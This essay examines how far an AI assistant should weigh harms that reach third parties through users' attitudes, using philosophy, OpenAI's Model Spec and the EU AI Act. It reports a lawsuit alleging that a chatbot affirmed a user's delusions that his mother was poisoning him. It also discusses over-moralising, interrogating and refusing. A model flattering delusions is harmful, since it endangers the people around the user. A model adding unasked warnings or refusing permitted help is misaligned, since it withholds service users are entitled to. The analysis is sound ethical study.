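Scanlon called his rule the Millian principle, after John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill accepted that speech can do harm but wanted the law to allow most harmful speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* discusses his example of a limit. Mill thought a newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers are "starvers of the poor", but that someone who says the same thing to an angry crowd outside a corn dealer's house may deserve punishment.

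The claim and the belief it produces are the same in both cases. But a newspaper reader has time to cool down and hear the dealer's side, while the crowd may act before anyone can answer.

A conversation with an assistant can resemble either case. Most users are alone and have plenty of time to reconsider, but a woman who is furious at midnight and has already drafted a message to her sister can send it within seconds. Mill also expected the benefits of open argument to go mainly to the "calmer and more disinterested bystander", who hears both sides. A private conversation has no bystander, and the sister doesn't hear what is said about her, so she can't respond. A one-sided claim is therefore riskier in a chat than in a newspaper, unless the assistant supplies the other side.

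### A speaker choosing its own words

Scanlon and Mill were writing about what states may forbid. A developer deciding how its assistant should reply is more like a speaker deciding what to say. Suppose a man tells a friend, on no evidence, that the friend's wife must be having an affair. The law doesn't forbid this, and probably shouldn't. But if the friend then starts reading his wife's messages, she can reasonably blame the man who made him suspicious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction between law and morality: people may need a legal right to say things that they have a moral duty not to say, because a state with the power to enforce that duty might abuse it.

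The user also remains free to make up her own mind if the assistant takes the sister into account. When it mentions that it has heard only one side, she has more to think about. Godfrey-Smith extends Scanlon's idea from governments to institutional rules and social norms, but he wants to protect people from interference, by which he means coercion or constraint. He says that politely arguing that somebody is making a mistake is not interference.

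One of Scanlon's worries does apply to assistants. He held that governments have no authority to control people's sources of information to make sure they hold certain beliefs. A popular assistant is such a source. A developer that chose every answer for its effect on users' conduct would have much the same power, and users could hardly detect its use. This worry is part of the objection that assistants would become paternalistic. It is a reason against some ways of preventing harm, such as leaving out true facts, but it doesn't make the harm to the sister unimportant.

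Scanlon himself gave up the principle. In a 1979 article, he noted that the principle would make it hard to justify laws against deceptive advertising or the ban on television advertisements for cigarettes, since the harm in both cases comes through what viewers believe. His original article had treated listeners as responsible for their own beliefs. In *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?*, Scanlon (2011) calls this appeal to autonomy a mistake because it is "implausibly broad".

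He still thinks governments may not restrict political speech on the ground that it will mislead citizens. His reason now is that people have an important interest in making up their own minds about politics, and that such a power would plainly threaten it. A law against false advertising may pose no such threat, and may even help people decide. On this later view, a listener's free choice no longer rules a harm out, and the harm has to be compared with the interests of speakers, audiences and third parties.

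Scanlon assigns third parties a general interest in living in a society with healthy politics and a lively culture. The sister's interest in a phone call is much more specific, but nothing in his method excludes it. Cohen-Almagor thinks Scanlon's later theory still protects speakers too strongly, sometimes to the detriment of the people they target.

Godfrey-Smith believes Scanlon retreated too far. He would keep the central idea and treat commercial settings as special, with an extra burden of honesty. An assistant sold by subscription seems to count as a commercial setting. He admits the boundary is hard to draw, since philosophy books are also for sale.

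### When somebody else completes the harm

Lawyers call a related idea *novus actus interveniens*, or new intervening act. If one person creates an opportunity for harm and a second person takes it by a free, deliberate and informed act, the law generally treats the second person as the cause. The classic treatment is *Causation in the Law* (1959), by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré.

In the English case of *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because the dead man was an adult who had freely chosen to inject a drug he knew to be heroin.

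But the case is a poor model for the father and the baby, because the man who died had chosen to inject the heroin, while the baby chose nothing. The Lords were also deciding whom to punish for something that had already happened. A developer chooses between replies while the harm can still be avoided, and it can have a good reason to avoid a harm even if no court would hold it liable.

Courts, too, sometimes hold one party responsible for a harm that another chose to commit. In *A Sensible Antiporn Feminism*, Eaton (2007) describes an American case, taken from the philosopher Don Adams, in which a company left its car parks unlit for weeks and a man was mugged there. He sued the company and won because its negligence had contributed to the attack. The mugger would also have been held fully responsible if the police had caught him. One party's responsibility does not reduce another's, so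 the assistant is still responsible for its part even though the father is responsible for his.

The simplest argument for counting such harms is that they are just as bad for the victim whether or not they pass through a user's choice. The sister misses the same calls whether a software fault lost her number or the woman decided not to ring. If a developer can foresee that one reply will lead to fewer calls than another, it has a reason to prefer the reply that leads to more.

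Without a limit, this argument would hold an assistant responsible for too much. Suppose a woman asks whether her employer may withhold her last month's pay. The correct answer is no, but if she says so at work, the employer may retaliate against a colleague. If an assistant had to treat that retaliation as its own doing, vindictive people could suppress correct answers just by being likely to react badly to them. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Bernard Williams objected more broadly that a theory counting only outcomes makes each of us responsible for what other people set out to do.

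Accounts of complicity try to explain when a person shares in someone else's wrong. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), argues that people who intentionally take part in what others do are accountable for it. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), think that knowingly contributing is enough. They think blame depends on factors such as how bad the main wrong is, how much the contributor adds to it and whether she shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

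These accounts explain why the assistant isn't responsible for the vindictive employer's revenge, since it doesn't join in his plan by stating the law correctly. They also fit the hurtful letter to the sister well, because the user has said what the letter is for. They help less with the reassuring reply, because nobody involved wants to hurt the sister and it is doubtful whether an assistant can share a purpose in Kutz's sense.

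Complicity also requires a wrongdoer. The landlord who ignores foreign names is one, but the father may honestly believe he is protecting his son. If he has done nothing wrong, the assistant can't be complicit in a wrong, even though the baby still gets measles. The argument from foreseeable consequences accounts for the harm to the baby better than any theory of complicity.

### Harm that works through attitudes

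Eaton's article describes a chain much like the one from an assistant's reply to a user's attitude, then to the user's conduct and the resulting harm. She hypothesizes that pornography which makes the subordination of women sexually exciting changes its consumers, who then act in ways that injure women. She defines harm as a setback to a person's interests, including interests the person doesn't know about. By that definition, the sister could be harmed even though she never learns why the calls stopped.

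Critics had replied that most men who use pornography never assault anyone, and that assaults also happen where there is little pornography. Eaton answers that this only refutes a claim nobody should make. Smoking causes lung cancer although most smokers don't get it and some non-smokers do. She defines a cause as something that comes earlier than its effect and makes it more likely:

P(harm | exposure) > P(harm | no exposure)

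She also expects the size of the effect to depend on the strength and length of the exposure, and on everything else in the person's life. Her example is John, a regular user of such pornography who volunteers ten hours a week in a shelter for battered women. We can learn little about him from an average for the whole population.

In Eaton's sense, a cause can be one of many, and it can work through someone's free decision. The assistant's reply can therefore be a cause of the delay even though the father decided freely.

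Eaton admits that the evidence for her hypothesis is weak. She asks for the further tests epidemiologists use, such as whether harm increases with more exposure and declines when exposure stops. The research on pornography was far from passing these tests. Many experiments had measured only attitudes, and those that looked at conduct had to use substitutes such as willingness to give electric shocks. Studies of chatbots have much the same gap.

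However, an assistant can't be to blame just because it made harm more likely. Suppose the woman asks who owned their mother's house, and the true answer is that her sister sold it without permission. Hearing that may do more to end the relationship than any flattery would.

Eaton objects to pornography because it endorses the degradation of women, by showing it as deserved and enjoyable and by linking it to a pleasure that people seldom control by reasoning. She does not object to depicting degradation, which a feminist documentary might also do. An assistant can likewise explain why the woman is angry, or describe the law that applies to the sale, without telling her that her sister had it coming.

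Eaton also thinks many of the harms she describes, if real, would justify condemnation and education but not state action. Someone can therefore count harms that pass through people's attitudes and still oppose banning the speech that causes them.

Immanuel Kant used a similar chain to explain what is wrong with cruelty to animals. He held that we owe duties only to rational beings, so a man who shoots his old dog once it can no longer work does not wrong the dog. But cruelty, he argued, dulls the sympathy the man needs when dealing with people. Kant makes this argument in his lectures on ethics and again in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), where he presents refraining from cruelty as a duty people owe to themselves. In the lectures, he mentions the belief that England kept butchers off juries because their trade had hardened them.

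Applied to an assistant, Kant's argument implies that hardening a user toward other people is a reason for concern even if nobody can yet identify a victim. For example, leaving a user a little more contemptuous of people who are slow or poor would count against a reply.

Robert Nozick doubted that the hardening spreads from one group to another, which is a factual question. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asked why someone who clearly distinguishes animals from people should become brutal towards people, and whether butchers commit more murders than others. His doubt applies to Kant's argument as much as to Eaton's. Kant's argument also has the strange implication that the suffering of the angler's fish would matter only if it made him rougher with human beings. Anyone who thinks that fish can suffer has a more direct reason to care what an assistant tells the angler about them.

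### Effects too small to notice

Even if harms through attitudes count in principle, each one may be too small to matter. Derek Parfit argued against this idea in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with a story about a thousand torturers. At first, each torturer had one victim and turned a dial a thousand times. The victim couldn't feel the difference made by any single turn, but after a thousand turns he was in agony. Later, each torturer instead pressed a button that turned the dial once for all thousand victims. The victims suffered exactly as before, yet no torturer made any victim's pain noticeably worse.

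It would be absurd to say that the torturers have stopped doing wrong. Parfit thought that a pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing. If so, each torturer adds a thousandth of an agony to a thousand people:

1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1

In Derek Parfit's example of the Harmless Torturers, a thousand torturers each add an unnoticeable amount of pain to each of a thousand victims. Parfit argued that each torturer inflicts as much pain in total as he did under the old method, when he tortured one victim alone. He also gave an argument for readers who deny that unnoticeable pains exist. Each torturer knows that he belongs to a group that together causes great suffering, and in Parfit's view that makes his act wrong even if it makes no difference by itself.

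The main reply is that this second argument gives no single torturer a reason to stop. On this view, a pain is as bad as it feels, so if no victim can feel one turn of the dial, one torturer who stays at home relieves nobody. The group does something terrible, but it doesn't follow that each member does. Julia Nefsky has pressed this point against several accounts of collective harm, asking what use it is to hold back if doing so will make no difference.

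The reply has little force for the developer of a popular assistant, who chooses the policy behind every response and so is like one torturer pressing all the buttons. Larry May, whom Eaton discusses, compares the harms of pornography to air pollution, for which no particular car or car maker is responsible. Responsibility is much easier to assign here because there are only a handful of large developers. A small developer can still say that its users would get the same flattery elsewhere, and if they would all leave, changing its product would help nobody.

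Many harms through attitudes are not small in Parfit's sense of being too slight to notice. In the invented figures for quarrels, one reply in a hundred prevents an apology. The person who would have received it may feel its absence keenly, and the other ninety-nine people lose nothing. A small chance of an ordinary harm is easier to reason about than an unnoticeable pain, and Parfit treats ignoring small chances as a separate mistake.

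His example of the torturers fits prejudice better. If an assistant made each of its users very slightly less friendly towards immigrants, a newcomer might meet hundreds of these users in a year without having an encounter worth complaining about, yet she could still find the town unwelcoming.

### Attitudes formed by falsehood or flattery

Scanlon's early argument and the rule about intervening acts both depend on the listener weighing reasons and deciding. How well this describes an assistant's user depends on what the assistant has told him.

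Suppose the assistant wrongly tells the father that waiting another year carries no risk because measles has died out. Even if he reasons well from there, his choice is free and deliberate but not informed, so by Hart and Honoré's test it does not break the chain of causation. In one of the clearest cases, where someone gives a nurse poison labelled as medicine, criminal law treats the nurse as an innocent agent and the person who deceived her as the poisoner.

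Scanlon's 1972 principle would not make an exception for lies, since false belief is the first kind of harm it excludes. Godfrey-Smith does make one, at least in theory, because lies damage the trust that makes open discussion worth protecting, so the usual case for tolerating speech doesn't cover them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seana Shiffrin similarly holds that free speech protects people's sincere attempts to share what they think, which rules out lies.

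An assistant's mistake about measles usually looks more like an honest error than a lie. Godfrey-Smith strongly opposes coercive measures against honest error, because everyone is still working out what is true and the authorities make mistakes too. Correcting a model doesn't coerce anyone, and the developer can check an answer about measles against good evidence. But the developer has no special access to the truth on contested political questions, so Godfrey-Smith's warning applies to developers there as much as to governments.

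Flattery is harder to classify because it need not contain any false statement. "You have every right to protect your peace of mind" is true of almost everyone. The user could discount it if she knew the assistant says it to nearly everybody, just as people discount a salesperson's opinion of how a coat looks. But the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments did not seem to notice the slant. Someone who mistakes flattery for an impartial judgement gives it more weight than it deserves, and her decision is less fully her own than she thinks.

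Some users know what they are getting. If a woman writes that she only wants somebody on her side tonight, she can take the reply as comfort, and her decision the next morning is more clearly her own. But she has accepted the risk of bad advice only for herself. If she never calls her sister again, part of the harm falls on her sister, who did not accept that risk.

The case against counting the harm is strongest when the user has acted on good information. Suppose the father asks about side effects, and the assistant correctly tells him that the measles vaccine occasionally causes a seizure brought on by fever, that these seizures very rarely do lasting damage, and that measles itself is far more dangerous. He thinks it over and waits anyway. An assistant that hid the risk of seizures to get the boy vaccinated would be treating the father as Scanlon's citizen refuses to let the state treat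 her. But the baby in the waiting room is in as much danger as if the father had been misled. If the developer found that one of two accurate and complete answers led fewer parents to delay, it would still have a reason to use that answer.

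## How much weight to give, and what the assistant should then do

If two answers about the measles vaccine serve the father equally well, a developer that gives any weight to the baby's health should pick the safer one. How much weight it gives matters only when the safer answer serves the father less well.

Take the woman who asks whether she was right to cut off her sister. Suppose flattery would bring her relief worth 1 unit of wellbeing, losing contact would cost her sister 200 units, and one such reply in a hundred leads to that loss. The expected harm is 200 ÷ 100 = 2 units, so the assistant should hold back the flattery if

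weight × 2 > 1

A weight of 1 means the sister's wellbeing counts as much as the user's, and a weight of 0 means it doesn't count. With these invented figures, any weight above one half is enough to protect the sister. Nobody can measure such units, but a developer can often tell that the user would lose very little, and in those cases even a small weight is enough.

### What should raise or lower the weight

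Probability, severity and reversibility mostly determine the size of the expected harm. The other considerations in this list affect how much of that harm the assistant should be responsible for.

- Probability: a woman with a final message already typed is likelier to act than one who is thinking aloud, so the same remark does more expected harm.
- Severity: a baby with measles loses more than a sister who misses one birthday call.
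- Reversibility: the woman can ring next month if a friend changes her mind, but nobody can undo brain damage from measles. An assistant will sometimes be wrong, so it should take more care where no one can correct the mistake later.
- Whether the victim is identifiable: the assistant can ask about a particular sister and learn whether she wants a call. It can't ask about a stranger in a waiting room.
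- Who raised the subject: if the assistant brings up the sister's selfishness unprompted, the woman would have lost nothing by its silence. She has a stronger claim to an answer she asked for.
- How the influence works: if the reply gives her true and relevant reasons, the decision is more fully hers than if the reply flatters or misleads her.
- How contested the value is: almost everyone wants babies not to catch measles, while people disagree deeply about eating meat. A developer that picks a side on meat may be wrong, and its model will repeat the error in every conversation.

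An assistant can easily give a harm too much weight because the victim is identifiable. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people will send many small donations for one little girl who needs an operation, but hardly react to news that worse hospitals will cause a few more deaths. A stranger's baby matters as much as the user's sister. The assistant should give a known victim more attention only because it has more information about what would help her.

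A developer can also easily count the same factor twice. Expected harm already includes probability and severity, so giving a severe harm more weight counts its severity again.

The assistant should treat disagreements about facts differently from disagreements about values. When the angler asks whether fish feel pain, the assistant can describe the evidence and say how strong it is. How much a fish's pain should count against an angler's enjoyment is a question about values, on which the developer has no special authority.

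### Four candidate rules

A developer could turn these considerations into any of four rules. Each applies only to harm that comes through users' attitudes, so even the most permissive one would leave other rules in place, such as a ban on helping to build weapons.

- No weight: the assistant gives the reply that serves the user best and ignores what the user's changed attitudes may do to anyone else.
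- Full weight: the assistant adds up the expected benefits and harms to everyone affected, counts non-users equally with the user, and gives the reply with the best total.
- Threshold: the assistant ignores expected harm to non-users below a fixed level and counts it in full above that level.
- Fair answer: the assistant does not encourage attitudes likely to hurt others by flattery, falsehood or omission. An omission counts only if a competent and impartial adviser would have included the missing point in answering the same question. The assistant does not otherwise try to improve the user's attitudes.

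The table shows what each rule implies for the sister, for the father who asks whether his son's measles vaccination can wait, and for someone who asks for a roast chicken recipe.

| Rule | Sister | Vaccination | Roast chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight | Approves of the break if approval serves the woman best | Explains the risk to the son, whom the father wants to protect, but may leave out the baby | Gives the recipe |
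| Full weight | Presses her to call if the sister would gain more than she would lose | Gives whichever answer leads to the most vaccinations | May suggest another dish, depending on how much chickens count |
| Threshold | Approves unless a harmful break looks likely enough | Depends on whether the level applies to one reply or to all of them | Depends on the same choice |
| Fair answer | Says that it has heard one side and judges only what her account supports | Explains the risks of the vaccine and of waiting, including the risk to others | Gives the recipe, with a safe cooking temperature |

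### The quarrel

If the assistant gives no weight to the sister's own loss, what it should say depends on what serving the woman means. If it means pleasing her tonight, the assistant should tell her she was right. If it means looking after her in the long run, the assistant may mention the sister, because the woman could come to regret losing her.

Giving full weight to harms to non-users has the opposite fault. Suppose the woman is calmer and happier without her sister, who misses her badly. If the sister's loss is larger than the woman's gain, full weight would require the assistant to try as persuasively as it can to talk the woman into calling. It would be advocating for her sister when she came for advice. A defender of full weight could reply that users would stop trusting such an assistant, and that this loss of trust should be counted too. That may be true, but it protects the woman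 only as long as she is likely to notice what the assistant is doing.

To give the harm full weight, the assistant would also have to estimate how the call would affect the sister, and one side's account of a quarrel is a poor basis for that estimate.

The threshold rule makes the assistant's behavior change suddenly. Suppose the developer sets the threshold at a one-in-twenty chance of serious harm. The rule lets the assistant flatter the woman while the chance is one in a hundred. Then she mentions that she is about to block her sister's number, which pushes the chance past the threshold, and the assistant starts raising the sister's point of view. The woman could fairly wonder why it hadn't done so earlier.

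Under the fair-answer rule, the assistant doesn't need to estimate the sister's feelings. It can tell the woman that her anger makes sense, that selling the house without asking her would be seriously wrong if it happened as she describes, and that it has heard only her account. If the woman reports that her sister has been taking their mother's money, the assistant can say, as an impartial adviser would, that the woman has good reason to keep her distance.

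Such an answer may be less pleasant to read than flattery, which participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated more highly. But the woman asked whether she had been right, and an assistant that would have said yes whatever she had done hasn't answered her question.

### The vaccination

The rules agree more often here because the father's aims and his baby son's interests mostly coincide. The son is technically a non-user too, but his father wants him healthy, so even an assistant that served only the father would explain that measles is dangerous.

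The rules differ more clearly on rubella, the third disease in the MMR vaccine. Rubella is usually mild in children but can severely damage a fetus if a woman catches it early in pregnancy, so the main reason to vaccinate a boy against it is to protect other people's pregnancies. If the father asks why his son needs protection against rubella, an assistant that gave other people no weight could tell him, accurately, that the boy has little to fear, and stop there. An assistant following the fair-answer rule would have to give the main reason, because any competent doctor would.

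Giving full weight to harms to non-users creates a problem when an assistant describes side effects. Suppose that leaving out the small risk of a fever seizure would raise vaccination by half a percentage point among two million parents. With the earlier figures, that would prevent about 120 cases of measles a year. An assistant that gave those cases full weight would then leave out the risk, unless the loss of trust would do more harm. It might well do more, since parents who learn that an assistant hid a risk may disbelieve it about other vaccines. Still, the father has little reason to believe an assistant that is honest only when it calculates that honesty does more good.

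For the threshold rule, the crucial choice is what to measure. By the same estimate, one over-accommodating reply causes

0.005 ÷ 85 ≈ 0.00006

cases of measles a year, or one case for about 17,000 replies. A level set for single replies would probably let this pass. A level set for all the replies together would catch it, but would also catch almost anything a popular assistant does, including its recipes. And a developer with a hundredth of the users could give the same bad answer, cause about one case a year and stay below the level.

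### The roast chicken

A chicken recipe barely affects the user's attitudes. He had decided to eat chicken before he asked, so the assistant is helping him do what he already planned. At most, the recipe strengthens a habit.

Giving these harms full weight may still require the assistant to mention how farmers raise chickens when a user asks about cooking one. Suppose one user in 500 would read the remark and cook something else, while the other 499 would find it mildly annoying. Whether the remark is worth making then depends on how a few weeks of a chicken's life compare with 499 small annoyances. Some philosophers would say the chicken's weeks of life obviously matter more, and many cooks would be just as sure of the opposite. The developer can't settle that dispute, yet under this rule the assistant would apply the developer's answer to everyone who asks.

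The fair-answer rule gives a clearer result. The assistant should include a safe internal temperature, about 74°C, because undercooked chicken can make the guests ill and any good cook would mention it. It doesn't need to bring up farming, because the user asked how to roast the chicken. If he asks whether the cheapest chicken had a decent life, the assistant has to describe how most of these chickens live to answer honestly. If he says that chickens don't feel anything, the assistant shouldn't agree.

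OpenAI (2025) took a similar approach in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which has since been replaced. In one example, a user asks whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. The approved answer mentions that adoption can save a life, then gives the advantages of each choice. The rejected answer lists only ethical, environmental and social reasons for adopting, and OpenAI faulted its "overly moralistic tone". The dogs' interests count as one relevant point because the question is about where to get a dog, but they do not decide the answer.

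### Which rule works best

The fair-answer rule works tolerably well in all three cases, and the assistant can apply it without predicting what the user will do or deciding how much a chicken's life is worth. Most of what the rule requires also benefits the user, who usually wants accurate answers.

It is weakest on omissions, because every answer leaves out nearly everything and a campaigner can describe almost any silence as misleading. Considering only omissions relevant to the user's question narrows the problem, but competent advisers still differ on when to raise something. For example, one family therapist would bring up the sister's feelings in the first five minutes, while another would wait for the third session.

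Critics of the rule can also ask why causing a bad attitude should be worse than failing to correct one. The landlord who distrusts foreign applicants may ask only for help with an advertisement. If the assistant writes an honest one, it has followed the rule but left the applicants no better off, when a remark about fair treatment might have helped one of them. The best reply is that a developer can know its assistant has flattered or misled someone, but it would have to guess which users need correcting, and a policy based on guesses would also affect everyone who doesn't need it.

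The rule gives no guidance on choosing between two accurate, complete answers when one leads fewer parents to delay vaccination. A developer could add a tie-breaker, but a developer who chose every phrase for its effect on users' conduct would be steering them. A reasonable limit is to use the tie-breaker only for values that hardly anyone disputes, and only if the developer would be willing to tell users about it. "We put the booking details first because it gets more children vaccinated" meets both conditions, but a similar sentence about a ballot measure would not.

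A threshold is still useful alongside the fair-answer rule because it can mark the point at which accuracy is no longer enough. If a user seems likely to injure somebody, the assistant should do more than give a balanced account. But the threshold makes little sense as a reason to flatter people while the danger is low.

### From an accurate answer to a refusal

The possible responses run from the least intrusive to the most:

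1. Answer accurately. The assistant tells the woman what her account supports and drops the flattery.
2. Mention the absent person's view once. It adds that her sister might describe the sale differently.
3. Ask a question. It asks what her sister said when they last spoke.
4. Decline one part. It helps her write a letter ending contact, but leaves out the line blaming her sister for their father's death.
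5. Refuse. It won't help with the letter at all.

The order is approximate. A question is generally more intrusive than a remark because the user can ignore a remark but has to deal with a question. Still, a gentle question can feel less intrusive than a blunt remark.

A single mention of the sister gives the woman something she may have overlooked and leaves her to judge it. Bringing the sister up in every reply is different. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion rose with the number of factual claims, so making five points on the sister's behalf would start to become a campaign to change the woman's mind.

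Complete neutrality may do too little. In one example in OpenAI's 2025 Spec, a user asks whether to break up with a man she is no longer sure she likes. The approved reply leaves the decision to her and asks when her feelings started to change, without mentioning the man. In a neighbouring example, a user wants to stop talking to all his friends because they never understand him. The approved reply points out that friends who don't understand right away may still care, and asks whether he has told them how he feels.

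The difference makes sense if the aim is to look after the user, since losing every friend would hurt him and leaving one man might not hurt her. It makes less sense from the point of view of the people they may leave. The sister's case falls between the two. The assistant has heard only the woman's side, and a reply that never mentions her sister does nothing to correct that, so the assistant should probably say something on the sister's behalf.

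Questions can also become an interrogation. OpenAI ruled out asking users about their intentions in order to decide whether to help them. Asking the woman what the sister said helps her think, while asking "Do you intend to hurt her?" mostly protects the developer. Anyone with bad intentions can also lie in response.

Refusing to answer is a poor way to prevent most harms that reach other people through a user's attitudes. If the assistant won't discuss the quarrel, the woman keeps her opinion and perhaps discusses it with a friend who agrees. If it won't answer the father's question about measles, he may get a worse answer elsewhere than the assistant could have given. Even when a user says he wants to shoot someone but doesn't ask for help doing it, the 2025 Spec treats a bare refusal as a minor fault and recommends a reply that encourages him to talk to somebody he trusts.

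Declining only the harmful part of a request is more useful, because the user still gets the help they are entitled to. The assistant can write the landlord's advertisement but decline to write a program that filters out foreign names, though ordinary rules against illegal conduct already cover that example.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec of 29 October 2026 gives some weight to people other than the user, but leaves much of the control with the user. The clearest account of its wording is 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report comparing it with the 18 August version. The Spec's section on care covers the people who appear in a task and those who use or rely on the result. The model should follow the social and professional norms of the setting.

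The sister seems to qualify because she appears in the woman's task. It is less clear what norms would require. People might expect a good friend to take the woman's side and a mediator to stay neutral, and users treat an assistant as both. Norms can also contribute to the harm. If most landlords in a town avoid foreign tenants, local custom does little to protect foreign applicants.

The Spec also covers side effects, meaning consequences of the model's work beyond what the user asked for. 日本時事新聞 reports that side effects that harm others more than social norms accept need explicit and specific permission. This rule suits an assistant that acts for its user, for example by sending emails or booking rooms. It's unclear whether a changed opinion is a side effect. If it is, the permission would presumably come from the user or the application's developer, so the woman could consent to harm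 to her sister.

The October revision made this protection easier to set aside. It moved the control of side effects from root to user level, two of the five levels of authority a principle in the Spec can have. Nothing in a conversation can override a root-level principle, but a user can switch off a user-level one by saying so. Mowshowitz regrets the move, although he reports Claude Opus's assessment that it changed nothing in practice, given what users could already do. He also dislikes that OpenAI's description of the purpose of root-level rules now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on privacy and the law.

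The protection against flattery is similar. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) describes a new rule that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. But a user can ask for a particular perspective, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that explicit instructions can override the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity. So the woman who wants someone on her side tonight can have that if she asks. Requiring her to ask is a safeguard because she then knows that she requested the support.

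The Spec's guidance on human agency asks the model to strengthen users' ability to understand their situation and decide for themselves. The model should encourage users to have contact with the people around them when this fits their goals, and should not turn a request for help into a lecture. In one example, a user who earlier asked the assistant not to let her order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. According to 日本時事新聞, simply placing the order and flatly refusing are both violations. In the approved reply, the assistant asks whether this is a deliberate exception or whether she would rather wait a little before deciding.

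The same approach would work for the woman who once said she wanted to patch things up with her sister. The assistant could remind her of this and ask whether she has changed her mind. But the approach doesn't help the sister if the woman has never wanted to see her again. The lava cake example and the Spec's example of an angry email both depend on what the user herself would want after some thought.

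Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples because several considerations favour the same answer, so they don't show what to do when the choice is hard. For non-users, the choice is hard when the user would be content, even on reflection, with something that hurts someone else. The Spec describes its five values as a way to handle tensions between individual and social benefit and between immediate requests and longer-term goals. The sister's case fits awkwardly under individual versus social benefit, since her interests conflict with another individual's.

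OpenAI has explicitly rejected giving these harms full weight. It writes that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. If models decided which instructions to obey based on what is good for society, OpenAI says it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In its example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first asking for an ethical justification, even though a successful tobacco company would kill some of its customers.

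That example is about supplying means, but the reasoning carries over to attitudes. In practice, OpenAI's position resembles the fair-answer rule with a threshold for grave dangers. The 2025 text banned the assistant from pursuing its own agenda through selective emphasis or by concealing relevant facts. Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The phrase about foreseeable consequences, which Newsroom America lists under minimising harm, could support a broader duty, but it is hard to know how far that duty goes without an example in which the user's choices harm someone outside the conversation.

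### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act mentions such people directly. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits anyone from selling, deploying or using an AI system if four conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques aim to distort a person's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision.
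- The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to "that person, another person or group of persons".

The words "another person" cover the sister and the baby, and "group of persons" could cover applicants with foreign names. Animals are not persons under the Act, so it does not protect the angler's fish.

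This prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025. Fines for breaking it can reach €35 million or, for a large company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is more.

The article requires both significant harm and a manipulative or deceptive method. It doesn't cover even severe harm if the father decided on good information, or manipulation that only leads someone to overpay for a coat. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, the company need not have intended the harm. But an honest mistake about measles is probably not a deceptive technique, and a court might not consider flattery "purposefully" manipulative if it emerged from training on users' ratings. A lost relationship may also fall short of significant harm.

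Proving the third condition would be difficult. Someone would have to show that the woman would have called her sister if the assistant had answered differently. Experiments need large groups to make this kind of comparison with a baseline, and this case involves one person.

Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to suspect a violation complain to a national authority. This gives the sister a right she doesn't have when replies are rated, but she can use it only if she finds out about the conversation.

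### The killing of Suzanne Adams

One American lawsuit concerns a non-user who could be identified from the user's conversations with a chatbot. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at her home in Connecticut, and then killed himself. In December 2025, her estate sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft in a California court. The estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced Soelberg's paranoid delusions over months and directed them at his mother. It says the chatbot agreed that a printer in the house was a surveillance device and that his mother and a friend of hers had tried to poison him through his car's air vents.

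These are one side's allegations, and a court would still have to decide whether the replies helped cause the killing. Soelberg was already in serious mental distress, so it matters what he would have done without the chatbot or with a better one. His own act also came between the replies and her death, though a delusional man is far from the free and informed agent whose act breaks the chain of causation.

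If the allegations are true, nearly every consideration favours giving the harm great weight. The victim lived with Soelberg, the harm was fatal, the replies influenced him through false claims, and nobody defends the result. The replies would be wrong whether the assistant gave such harms full weight, applied a threshold or followed the fair-answer rule. Even an assistant that cared only about Soelberg should have stopped agreeing with him.

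OpenAI's Spec, published between the killing and the lawsuit, prohibited the assistant from encouraging delusions, a root-level principle that no user could waive. In its examples, the response becomes more intrusive as the signs of danger increase. When a user who shows no distress believes that newscasters can read his thoughts, the assistant should acknowledge the feeling and ask about times when the newscasters mentioned nothing related. When a user with the same belief says it is stressing him out, that reply is no longer enough, and the assistant should suggest talking to a clinician or someone he trusts.

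However, the rule describes the danger as the user's "mental or emotional distress". Newscasters are in little danger from a viewer at home, but when a user believes that his mother is poisoning him, she may be in more danger than he is, and the assistant should take into account that they live together. It could say plainly that it sees no evidence of poisoning, urge him to get help that day, and ask whether he has thought of hurting her. That question would be intrusive in an ordinary family quarrel, but it is justified here.

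The estate knows much of what ChatGPT told Soelberg because he posted hours of video of the conversations online. According to the complaint, OpenAI declined to hand over the full record.

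## When counting these harms goes too far

A developer could respond to the killing of Suzanne Adams by training its assistant to look for possible victims in every conversation. Praising a weekend flight encourages a habit that warms the climate, praising a cheap T-shirt may help keep a dangerous factory in business, and praising a roast chicken may add to the demand for farmed chickens. If every expected harm counts, however small, the assistant has a reason to comment on all three.

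Judging each remark separately makes the problem worse. Suppose a remark has one chance in 10,000 of preventing a harm of 200 units, and annoys the user by 0.01 units. The expected benefit is

200 ÷ 10,000 = 0.02

so the remark looks worth making. But someone who asks twenty questions a week would get about a thousand such remarks a year. She would soon stop reading them, including the one about measles.

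The estimates are also too uncertain to rule out many remarks. The estimate for measles was uncertain by a factor of thirty, and measles is among the best understood cases. On most topics, anyone who wants the assistant to comment can find a plausible figure to justify the comment.

### Four failures

Suppose a man asks for help with a speech to his town council against a homeless shelter planned for his street. The people who would sleep there are non-users, and writing the speech may harden his attitude towards them. An assistant that gives them too much weight can fail him in four ways:

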